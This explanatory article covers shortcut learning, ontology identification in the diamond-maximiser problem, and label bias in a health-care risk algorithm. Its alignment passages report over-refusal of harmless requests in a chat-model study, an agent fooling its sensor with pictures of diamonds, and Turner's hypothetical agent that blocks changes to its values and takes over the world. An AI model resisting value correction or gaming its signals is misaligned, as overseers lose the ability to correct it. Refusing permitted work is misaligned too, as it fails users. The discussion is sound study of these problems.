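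This may also resolve a disagreement with Hermann and colleagues, who had concluded that a bias towards shortcuts is inevitable in a network with one hidden layer of nonlinear units, but not in a linear one. According to Lim and colleagues, that analysis assumed tightly packed clusters, the case in which their own formula gives no bias. They also tested an older explanation, that the preference for the shortcut arises because the usual loss function keeps pushing the network's scores further from zero. Penalising large scores didn't remove the preference, so that can't be the only cause.

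The theory covers only linear networks and idealised clusters, but some of it also held for a common image network, ResNet-18. Lim and colleagues took a version already trained on other pictures and trained it further on two standard benchmarks. Waterbirds shows birds in front of water or land, and the background matches the kind of bird in 95% of training pictures. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether their hair is blond, which is correlated with being a woman in that collection. In both, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true ones. The network's test answers also agreed more with the shortcut labels, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had found those labels by looking at the test answers.

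### Simple rules come first

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to find simple rules before complicated ones, which researchers call the simplicity bias. This bias usually helps. Most of the 16.8 million rules that fit the data in the ten-feature example are arbitrary and useless, and a learner with no preference among them would do no better than chance on the unseen cases. Every learner that generalises has some bias of this sort.

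That makes the bias hard to remove without harming generalisation. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), researchers planted links between family names and personal attributes in language models' training data to study the confident false answers that result. For a simplified version of the problem, they proved that kernel methods which generalise well must rely on such correlations. A method that memorises its training data can avoid relying on them, but it doesn't generalise.

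A rule can be simple for a network to learn but irrelevant to what its designers intended. Once the network has learned a simple rule, there is less pressure on it to learn anything else. Most classifiers train on a loss of the form log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the label times the score. Each example pushes on the network's weights with a strength of 1/(1 + eᵐ), which shrinks as the margin grows. At the start all margins are near zero, so each of the 1,000 cow and camel photographs pushes with a strength of about 0.5, for a total of about 500.

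Suppose the network learns the background first, until it adds or subtracts 2.94 from the score. The 950 ordinary photographs now have a margin of 2.94 and push with a strength of 0.05 each. The 50 exceptions have a margin of −2.94 and push with 0.95 each:

950 × 0.05 = 47.5 and 50 × 0.95 = 47.5

The two groups pull the background's weight in opposite directions, so it stops growing. The total push toward learning the shape is then 95, down from 500, and half of it comes from the 50 exceptions. If only one of the 1,000 photographs were an exception, the push would be about 2. Pezeshki and colleagues analysed this effect in 2021 under the name gradient starvation, because one feature uses up the gradient that another would need to grow.

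### A proof for one small case

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a learner can pick a shortcut this way even when the intended rule is always right. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The intended rule is exclusive-or (XOR), which makes the label +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither of these numbers predicts the label on its own. The third number is the shortcut, and it equals the label except in a fraction λ of cases. The remaining numbers are noise.

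They trained a network with one hidden layer by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using a fresh random batch of examples at every step. Earlier work had shown roughly how much data such a network needs to learn XOR when there is no shortcut. With that much data and the shortcut present, the network's accuracy tends to 100% on ordinary cases and 0% on the exceptions as d grows.

The proof follows the weights through training. In a very short opening phase, each hidden unit's weight on the third number takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. From then on the shortcut grows exponentially. Nothing slows the XOR feature yet, and it grows by a similar multiple at each step, but its initial boost is smaller by a factor of about √d, or 10 if there are 100 inputs. In the last and longest phase, the margins on ordinary cases become large, so those cases barely change the weights and the XOR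 feature almost stops growing.

The result assumes that the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs, d, grows, which may not hold for real data. If the share stays constant, the shortcut eventually grows past the point where the two groups balance, then begins to shrink, so the network may still learn XOR. In simulations with 100 inputs and enough exceptions, some hidden units learned XOR at around step 500 while others kept the shortcut, and the network went on to classify both groups perfectly.

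LaBonte and Muthukumar don't have a full proof for a constant share of exceptions, but they worked out an idealised version with a single unit. There the XOR feature grows at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ)

The first part, 2λ(1 − λ), is the leftover push from the cow example. With 5% exceptions, it equals 0.095, or 95 per 1,000, and the whole rate is 0.28. With 0.1% exceptions, the whole rate falls to 0.014, so the network would need about twenty times as long to learn the intended rule.

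This suggests that networks often rely on the shortcut for a long time before they learn the intended rule, and training may or may not run long enough for that to happen. But the simulations drew new examples at every step, while most training sets are finite. A network that sees the same 50 exceptions repeatedly can memorise them. Lim and colleagues point out that networks can fit such examples almost perfectly in training and still get similar ones wrong afterwards. In that case the exceptions no longer correct the network's reliance on the shortcut, and more training doesn't help.

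### Where the shortcut sits

If the network has learned only the background, we would expect no trace of the shape inside it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) investigated this in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. They split each of four kinds of image network into six blocks of layers. Each task had a clean dataset and a skewed one, in which a watermark, a background or a person's gender was correlated with the label. They trained some blocks on clean data and the rest on skewed data, and counted errors on clean test images.

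Several blocks contributed to the shortcut, the earlier ones mostly by encoding the misleading feature and the later ones mostly by losing the useful feature. The last layer, which turns the network's internal description of a picture into an answer, mattered most for that loss. When the skew was heavy, training this layer on clean data and the rest on skewed data eliminated 67% to 88% of the extra errors, depending on the task and the network.

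Much of the information about the intended feature was therefore still in the network, but the last layer wasn't using it. This fits the XOR simulations, in which the same network contained units for the shortcut and units for the true rule. But the blocks that encoded the shortcut varied with the dataset and the type of network, and watermarks tended to show up in earlier blocks than gender. Tsoy and Konstantinov concluded that repairs aimed at particular layers would have to vary too.

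### Do scale, pretraining and augmentation remove the problem?

Branwen thinks a modern network would be very unlikely to repeat the mistake in the tank story, and gave six reasons, written with the image networks of 2017 in mind. Developers usually standardise the brightness of images before training. They also add altered copies of each image, such as cropped, flipped, brightened or darkened ones, which is called data augmentation. The networks have a built-in tendency to respond to edges and shapes. They train on huge collections with many categories and photographers, or start from a network that has (pretraining), and no simple trick works for a thousand categories at once. The last two reasons are that the mistake would be easy to notice, because a picture of what the network responds to would look odd, and because a network that detected only brightness couldn't point to where the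 tank was.

This argument is convincing for brightness. The more important claim is that networks in general rely less on shortcuts as they train on more data and more tasks, and Branwen's own collection of cases has evidence on both sides. In a 2019 comparison by Lapuschkin and colleagues, an older method recognised horses by the copyright watermark on the photographs, while a deep network used the horse itself. The same network may have recognised aeroplanes by the sky behind them. In a competition to identify fish, an entrant's pretrained network seemed to solve the task almost at once but then failed on new photographs, because each boat caught different fish and the network could use the boat to identify them.

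Tsoy and Konstantinov's main experiments all started from pretrained networks, so they give a fair idea of how far pretraining goes. These are the error rates on clean Waterbirds images:

| Network | Trained on clean data | Background made to match in 15 of 16 images | In 127 of 128 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 2.5% | 10.7% | 25.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.1% | 8.5% | 18.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.8% | 3.7% | 10.9% |

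The skew increased errors in all three models, even though they were pretrained. ConvNeXt-T, the most modern, made the fewest errors in every column, but the skew still multiplied its errors by more than four in the milder case and by more than thirteen in the other.

For size, the largest comparison is by Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They tested 194 public models that match pictures to text, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights). For shortcuts they used CelebA and UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which both the background and a second object, such as a cow or a traffic light, can suggest the wrong type of car. They scored each model by its accuracy on the group of images it did worst on, and calculated rank correlations, where 1 means that bigger always goes with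 better and 0 means no relation:

| Correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Bigger models were better at ordinary recognition but hardly any better at resisting two shortcuts at once. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones scored 4.2 points lower on average on the worst UrbanCars group. Scores rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, so this is weak evidence that size does harm, but better evidence that it doesn't reliably help. One plausible reason is that larger models make better use of context. Size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 on images where the background and object both matched the car, but at only 0.16 where neither did.

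More data was associated with fewer failures, which supports part of Branwen's argument. The evidence for carefully filtered data is weaker than Sarridis and colleagues suggest. They report a 25-point gain from curation, based on models trained on one filtered dataset, which averaged 78.7%, and models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size, which averaged 54.1%. But the models also differed in other ways, and those trained on another curated dataset of about that size averaged 49.7%. All the models were also much smaller than today's largest systems.

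*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested larger commercial models with questions about photographs. One photograph shows a person holding an umbrella in visible sunshine, and the umbrella can mislead a model into answering that it's raining. On 124 such questions, all fifteen models did worse than random guessing, which would get 40.7% right. The best model got 37.9%. The same models got between 64% and 85% right on ordinary questions from the same sources.

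The below-chance scores sound worse than they are because of how the questions were chosen. Yang and colleagues began with 55,911 questions, kept the 11,225 that OpenAI's GPT-4o got wrong, and narrowed them down to those where a misleading feature seemed to be the reason. The scores therefore don't measure how often such errors happen in use, and GPT-4o was bound to do badly. The researchers also used Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max to decide which questions to keep, which put those models at a disadvantage too, though a smaller one. Scores from models not used in the selection are more informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, got 27.4% right. All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier.

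More recent evidence comes from text. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) asked eight large language models whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, then repeated the test with all the nouns deleted. People find many of the resulting sentences impossible to judge, so a model that still does well must be using something else. The paper measured how much of each model's lead over guessing remained. Guessing among three answers is right about 33% of the time, so a model that falls from 90% to 62% keeps about half its lead.

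On MNLI, an older test in which words such as "not" often give away a contradiction, the seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their lead. On ANLI, whose writers had to write sentences that fooled strong models, they kept 23% to 29%, except for two OLMo models, which kept less. Size made little difference. The OLMo model with 7 billion parameters kept 68% on MNLI, and the one with 32 billion kept 70%.

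The models might have memorised MNLI, since it has been online for years. To check, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new sentence pairs based on text written after 1 September 2026. With the nouns deleted, all eight models kept more of their lead on new pairs written in MNLI's style than on pairs written without its giveaways. When the researchers deleted the small function words instead, the pattern reversed. This is good evidence that the giveaways matter and memory doesn't. It's less clear how much the models rely on the giveaways when the sentences are complete, because a model that can guess from "not" when the nouns are missing may still use the nouns when they are there.

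The one model that reasons before answering, Grok 4.7, was an exception. It kept 43% of its lead on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, so the older test's giveaways seemed to help it much less. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it on only 400 items per task and advise caution. But if other reasoning models show the same pattern, reasoning before answering may reduce reliance on this kind of shortcut more than model size does.

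A more basic limit of data augmentation is that it only affects the features somebody thought to vary. If developers randomly brighten and darken the tank photographs enough, overall brightness stops predicting the label. But flipping and cropping photographs of cows leaves the cows standing on grass, so grass still predicts the label. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, studied the case where the shortcut is known and the model is already trained. They had a second model rewrite each input so that the shortcut took different values, then averaged the first model's answers over the versions. This worked better than other methods that leave the model unchanged. They also proved that some weighted average of this kind is the best possible predictor that ignores the shortcut. But the right weights depend on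 the training data, and in general nobody can work them out from the trained model and unlabelled test cases.

With chat models it is often hard to tell what the shortcut is. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, and it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. They ran an automated search for inputs that trigger ordinary behaviours where they are inappropriate, and scored 75 of the results for each model and behaviour. Opus 4.5, the largest model in that family, wrongly refused a harmless request in 1% of them, against 100% for the smaller Haiku and Sonnet. Opus was the worst of the three at writing code that nobody needed, at 32% against 28% and 15% for the other two. These percentages come from a search for failures, so they don't measure how often the failures occur in everyday use. Murray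 and colleagues attribute the failures to underspecification, because the training examples show the model that it should sometimes correct the user or write code, but rarely show when it shouldn't.

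## What does the diamond example add to the tank story?

In the tank story, a few photographs of tanks on cloudy days would have exposed the shortcut. Better training examples can't prevent the failure in the diamond example, because it can happen even when every label is correct and the system has learned exactly the rule its designers intended. The rule refers to things in the system's model of the world, so it can fail when that model changes.

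### From atoms to nuclei

Soares imagined programmers who want a machine to produce diamond. They think of physics in terms of atoms, so they define the amount of diamond in an outcome as the number of carbon atoms that bond covalently to four other carbon atoms. They label each training outcome by counting these atoms. Methane scores 0, because its one carbon atom bonds to four hydrogen atoms. Graphite also scores 0, because each atom bonds to only three other carbon atoms. A speck of diamond scores almost its full number of atoms, because only those at the surface bond to fewer than four other carbon atoms.

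The machine rates outcomes as they are represented in its world model, so the programmers study how that model is built and write a tool by hand to find atoms in it. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, illustrates this step with a deliberately unrealistic format. Each atom in the model is an object with a type number, 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to. The tool counts the objects of type 6 whose list contains exactly four others of type 6.

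Later the machine finds that a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons explains its observations better. The new model has no objects of type 6. It represents a carbon atom as a cluster of particles, which the tool doesn't recognise. The tool therefore returns 0 whether an outcome is full of diamond or has none.

One might expect the machine to stop doing anything, but it still gives some tiny probability ε to the old picture, in which atoms are basic objects. Its estimate for each action is

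expected diamond = (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × (count if atoms are basic)

The first term is zero whatever the machine does, so the second term determines its choice, however small ε is. Suppose ε is one in a billion. One plan would make a tonne of diamond in the nuclear world and none in a world of basic atoms. Another would make no diamond in the nuclear world but add 100 diamond atoms in the other one. The tonne of diamond scores 0 and the 100 atoms score 0.0000001, so the machine chooses the second plan.

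Arbital works through a similar case with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. The article restricts AIXI to hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms. Some of these hypotheses are consistent with the results of quantum experiments. The simplest of them describes a universe containing an enormous computer, also made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamond in the universe outside the simulation, and it isn't obvious what an observer would see it do.

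### What the label refers to

The tank photographs leave the concept open, since "tank" and "sunny" fit them equally well. In the diamond example, the concept is precisely defined, and the rule can be right about every outcome the atomic model can describe. A held-out test wouldn't reveal a problem, because the held-out outcomes are also described in atomic terms. The problem arises when the machine's description of the world changes, even though the world itself hasn't, and the label no longer refers to anything. This differs from an ordinary distribution shift. When Zech and colleagues tested their pneumonia networks in Indiana, the patients were different but the X-rays were still grids of pixels.

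A tank detector can't fail in this way, because its input is always a photograph. Designers could give the diamond machine the same protection by defining its goal in terms of sensor readings, whose format never changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, found this unsatisfactory, because a signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that designers care about, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal. An agent whose goal was to see diamonds could hold pictures of them up to its webcam. The same difficulty comes up again in the thought experiment of a diamond in a guarded vault.

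In this literature, an ontology is the set of things and states that a model uses to describe the world. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what a label refers to inside a system's own model, which may change. The Arbital article describes two difficulties. The programmers may not know what diamond is made of, since there could be something more fundamental than quarks, or they may know what it is but not which part of the machine's model represents it. According to the article, trouble is likely to start long before the machine discovers new physics, because the machine will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds first.

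Changing the model can also bring back the tank problem. Once the machine's model includes neutrons, it has to classify carbon-14 as carbon or not. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same bonds, but it slowly decays into nitrogen. Outcomes described purely in terms of atoms contain no information about neutrons, so labels that were perfect before now fit "six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons" equally well. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, once we think of persons as combinations of brain regions and abilities. More facts about chimpanzees don't settle that, because part of the question is what we want to value.

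### Why diamond?

If nobody can give human values to a machine, the whole reason might be that those values are complicated. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, removed this explanation by asking for a program that would create as much diamond as physically possible, given a computer as large as you like. Diamond has a definition in physics, and speed isn't a concern, but the task was still unsolved and, in his view, extremely hard.

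Yudkowsky defined a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, which settles the question about carbon-14. The score for a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The details didn't matter to him as long as the highest score went to something people would call diamond. The central atom of neopentane, a gas, also bonds to four carbon atoms and would count. But the molecule's other four carbon atoms wouldn't, so a machine with limited carbon would still score far higher by making diamond.

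The full task also involves other problems, such as how an agent should reason about itself and about other agents that can predict it. Yudkowsky therefore described a simpler version, in which the agent's computer is outside the physical world and there are no such agents. He thought the main remaining difficulty would plausibly be ontology identification.

### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc, who worked at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), proposed a procedure for small models. The agent keeps its old utility function U, which scores each state of the old model. It then builds a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one, and scores a new state s as U(φ(s)). The map can also spread a new state over several old ones, in which case the score is an average of theirs.

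To choose the map, de Blanc required that each model be able to stand in for the other. Every action x has a table Tˣ of the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Let ψ be a second map that goes from old states to new ones. To predict what an action does in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The procedure looks for the maps that make such detours as accurate as possible, by minimising

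Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two tables agree and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation of the first. (The formula as published has an extra map in the two sensor terms. This looks like a slip, since it doesn't match the paper's own explanation and the tables wouldn't fit together.)

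In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The second column below shows the map that de Blanc's program found. The third column gives the resulting scores for his goal, and the last column gives the scores if the goal had been to stand on old square 3.

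| New square | Matching old square | Score if the goal is old square 4 | Score if the goal is old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

So the agent still goes to the right end, as anyone would hope. With old square 3 as the goal, the answer is less clearly right. If the designers meant "one step from the right end", new square 3 should be worth nothing. If they meant "two steps from the left end", new square 3 should be worth everything and new square 4 nothing.

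The map isn't perfect, because four squares can't fully match five. For example, moving right from new square 2 takes the agent to new square 3. The detour through old squares 2 and 3 gives new square 3 a probability of only 28%, with most of the rest on new square 4.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it wouldn't be practical for large models, which rules out anything like a model of atoms. The search also got stuck in several places, and he reported the best of ten runs. More fundamentally, the choice of map depends only on how well the models predict each other, not on the goal, so the map could lose a distinction that matters a great deal to the goal but hardly at all to predictions. De Blanc gave no proof that the best-matching map preserves what the designers meant, and we can check this in the corridor example only because we already know what we want the answer to be.

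### Re-reading the old data

Soares suggested that the machine could go back to its training data whenever its model improves. Suppose the programmers labelled laboratory scans of 1,000 minerals, and the machine's first model represents the diamonds in them as carbon atoms. When a better model represents those atoms as nuclei with six protons, the machine can reinterpret the scans and fit a new rule to the same labels. Soares thought this approach was promising but would need new ideas to state it formally.

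The suggestion works only if the labels are attached to observations. If the programmers described some outcomes directly in atomic terms, the machine has no scan to look at again. Fitting a new rule also means learning from examples again, so it can go wrong in the way the tank detector did. The machine might learn to identify whatever makes the scanner report diamond. Arbital discusses defining diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds, which would prevent this if it worked. But a picture has many causes, including the lighting and the person who put the stone on the table. Someone would have to specify which cause counts, and the model would have to be transparent enough for a program to find that cause in it.

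The machine could also ask its programmers when in doubt, but it would first have to identify them in its new model. If its definition of a programmer involves carbon atoms, it faces the same problem as it did with diamond.

A reader who commented under the Arbital article thought the whole problem was "an artifact of the toy example". The reader argued that diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition into the machine's model by hand, which wouldn't work for any realistic goal. A machine that had learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same learning mechanism again after its model of physics changed. The reader said the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have had the same response independently, but the reader still thought that getting agents to care about things in the world was a real problem.

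This is a good objection to the hand-written tool, and it also changes how the machine could fail. A machine that relearns its concepts would act on a new rule rather than become indifferent to nearly everything, but that rule could still pick out something other than diamond.

### Goals above the level of atoms

People model the world at several levels, and they hardly ever think about rings or tables as collections of atoms. If the machine's model also has several levels, the programmers could define the goal at the level where diamond is a kind of stone, and a revolution in physics might not change that level. An engineer's idea of a wing didn't change when physicists discovered quarks. Soares suspected that ontology identification would require a better understanding of multi-level models. According to Arbital, nobody had yet proposed how to do probability theory with them, even assuming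 unlimited computing power. The idea also assumes that the upper level stays the same and that the machine can correctly reconnect it to the new physics below.

How hard this is may depend on the kind of change. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that people have treated a wide range of problems as one, even though these problems differ in difficulty and need different methods. One broad group concerns how finely a model divides up the world (its granularity), and the corridor example seems to belong to that group.

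In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about which concepts are sure to survive a change of model. They consider two models that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may use completely different hidden variables. In each model, the hidden variables must account for everything the two parts have in common. A variable in the old model is guaranteed to be a function of the new model's variables, whatever those turn out to be, exactly when it can also be worked out from either part alone. If each part separately reveals the variable, then it is something the parts have in common, so the new model's variables must determine it too.

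Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable region of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and once you know it, the details of one region reveal almost nothing about a distant one. De Blanc's paper opens with an agent that keeps a region at a certain temperature and no longer knows how to apply that goal when quantum physics replaces the atoms in its model of the world. But the theorem suggests that this goal could carry over to the new model.

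It's less clear whether diamond meets the conditions. You can tell that a stone is diamond from either half of it, so the kind of material may well qualify. The number of atoms, which the machine is supposed to maximise, doesn't qualify, because one half won't tell you how big the other is. Perhaps the machine could carry over the concept of diamond and then count the atoms again. The conditions only need to hold approximately. But Wentworth and Lorell prove that a translation exists without showing how to find it. They also assume that the old and new models agree about the parts in question, so their proof doesn't cover a concept that depended on the old model's mistakes.

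### Starting from a model that has the concept

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner (2022) proposed to skip defining diamond. Large models trained to predict data from the real world probably acquire a concept of diamond much like ours, so the trainer's job is to get an agent to act on that concept. He wrote the proposal as a story about a future system and warned that many of the details would be wrong.

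In the story, the developers start with a large pretrained model and teach it to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom are walking towards diamonds. Then they use reinforcement learning to reward the robot for approaching a diamond. To stop it from learning "go to shiny things", they also penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs and white shiny objects. These are distinguishing cases, the same remedy the tank detector needed. The tasks get harder, from walking to a diamond, to winning simulated games of chess, to solving real-world mazes, but each ends at a diamond. The developers also offer choices such as two diamonds for certain or a 50% chance of five, and reward the gamble because it yields more on average.

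As the agent learns more about the world, it could replace its concept of diamond with one very unlike ours. Turner thought that training would protect the original concept, because decisions based on it already earn the reward, leaving little pressure to learn a substitute. This is gradient starvation, the same effect that can leave a network relying on grass to recognise cows without properly learning their shape, but here it helps the designers. In his scenario, the agent eventually understands its own training, sees that a change in its values would lead to fewer diamonds, and prevents the change. It then takes over the world and makes a great many diamonds. Turner accepted that ending because the exercise only tests whether developers can choose what an AI ends up valuing.

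A network can encode the intended concept and still use a shortcut to answer. Adding Turner's sapphires and chairs to the training data would help, but only against the shortcuts that somebody thought of.

The proposal protects the concept only if what the network learns early shapes what it learns later, and one commenter questioned whether it would. The commenter suggested that the order of training may matter less in very large networks because each update is small, but was unsure because such networks also train on more data, which could cancel this out. Another objection concerns mistakes in the reward, which are a form of mislabelled data.

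Soares replied in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022). He expected that tasks hard enough to make the agent intelligent would also give it goals unrelated to diamonds, and that it would learn to value near misses such as glitter or being close to diamonds. He thought nobody could predict which of these conflicting goals would prevail once the agent began to reflect on them. Turner agreed that the agent would acquire other goals, and that a main risk to the plan was that the diamond goal would not form properly. But he argued that if diamonds were already the strongest influence on the agent's decisions, it would reject any new set of goals that led to fewer diamonds. This seems right, but it assumes that the agent can still recognise diamonds when it makes that choice.

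They also disagreed about the exercise. Soares thought the original problem was to aim an idealised agent at one simple thing, and that building a robot that makes plenty of diamonds wouldn't teach anyone how to do that. Turner hadn't claimed to solve that problem. He thought an agent devoted to a single quantity was unnatural to build and that MIRI had chosen the wrong problem.

Turner listed five open questions. Two, whether the concept forms and whether it comes to drive the agent's behaviour, concern early training, so he expected experiments on existing models could help answer them. Another is ontology identification again. An agent that takes itself for a robot may discover that it is a program running across a server farm, and then it's unclear what being near a diamond would mean. He proposed no experiment for that question and expected more thinking to resolve it.

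## What if the labels themselves measure the wrong thing?

Unlike the labels in the tank story and the diamond example, which were all correct, many real labels are wrong. Some are wrong in a consistent direction, like those from the "report spam" button. Label bias is a systematic difference between the proxy label and the target concept. A bigger dataset doesn't correct label bias and usually makes the system reproduce it more exactly.

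### Why more data doesn't help

Suppose a system predicts a number from an input x, and training minimises the squared difference between its prediction f(x) and the label y′. Let m(x) be the average label among all cases with input x. The expected error then splits in two:

E[(f(x) − y′)²] = E[(f(x) − m(x))²] + E[(y′ − m(x))²]

The second term doesn't depend on the rule, and the first is zero when f(x) = m(x). The best possible predictor therefore outputs the average label for each input. If the label equals the target y plus a bias b(x) plus noise that averages out to zero, then

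m(x) = E[y | x] + b(x)

More data brings the learned rule closer to m(x), which includes the bias.

Suppose two patients both need 10 units of care. The first gets all the care she needs, so her access is 1.0. The second lives far from a clinic and can't easily take time off work, so her access is 0.7. If cost is need times access, their care costs 10 and 7. A hospital that offers extra help to everyone with a predicted cost of at least 8 will enrol only the first.

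Now suppose the costs of patients like the second vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 3. If a developer estimates their average cost from nine patients, the estimate has about a 16% chance of being above 8, in which case the second patient gets help by luck. With 900 patients, the estimate will almost certainly be within 0.3 of 7, and she has practically no chance of getting help. The expected squared error, measured against her true need, falls from 10 to 9.01, and adding more patients can never bring it below 9.

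The tank photographs included no distinguishing cases, so adding some would have helped. Here the second patient is a distinguishing case, and the data already contain many patients like her, but their labels support the wrong answer. A system would score better on a held-out test by repeating that answer. The same would be true in external validation at another hospital if patients there face the same obstacles.

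Finding the bias requires a measure of need that doesn't come from the label. At a predicted cost of 8, a patient with full access has a need of 8, while a patient with access of 0.7 has a need of 8/0.7 ≈ 11.4. With an independent measure of need, an investigator can compare patients with the same score and see whether one group is sicker.

### Costs in place of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for a commercial product that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year.

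The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medication and past costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients scoring above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. Those above the 55th were referred to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The main sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

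At the 97th percentile, Black patients had on average 26.3% more active chronic conditions than White patients (4.8 compared with 3.8). This count is also a proxy, because it includes only conditions a doctor has diagnosed, but clinical measurements showed a similar pattern. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

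The algorithm predicted cost almost without racial bias. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The bias came from the relation between cost and illness. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Comparing average spending would have hidden this gap, because Black patients were sicker and so cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540).

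All of these patients were insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues pointed to other research on transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients, but they couldn't tell from their data how much each contributed.

The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health had been chosen.

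### What changing the label did

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors in the same way on the same patients, changing only the label. The table shows how much of each outcome fell to the 3% of patients with the highest scores, and how many of those patients were Black:

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
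|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of the three would be a reasonable choice by the usual measures of accuracy, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients of its own. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias, but the test measured improvement only by the number of active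 chronic conditions, and the paper doesn't report what happened to patients under the new index.

Whether a label is biased depends on its intended use. An insurer planning next year's budget wants to predict costs, and for that purpose the original algorithm had no label bias. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a piece of data is adequate only for a particular claim, and that reviewers should ask about the target before they ask about accuracy or fairness. The hospital's target was arguably how much a patient would benefit from the programme, rather than cost or illness. Health systems assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most, and none of the three labels tests that assumption.

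Adebamowo and colleagues also warn about labels that mark people as healthy when they simply haven't been tested. Suppose 10% of people in each of two districts have a disease, and doctors test 80% of people in one district and 40% in the other. If the records count everyone without a positive test as healthy, they will show rates of 8% and 4%. A predictor trained on them will rate the second district as half as risky. If doctors then use its scores to decide whom to test, the difference may never go away.

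### When extra inputs make it worse

Developers commonly give a predictor every input they have, on the assumption that useless ones will do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel proved that this can fail under label bias. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), they compared a predictor that uses the inputs x with one that also uses an extra input z. Both learn to predict the label y′. Adding z changes the squared error on the true target y by

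E[Var(y′ | x)] − E[Var(y′ | x, z)] − 2E[Cov(f(x, z), y | x)]

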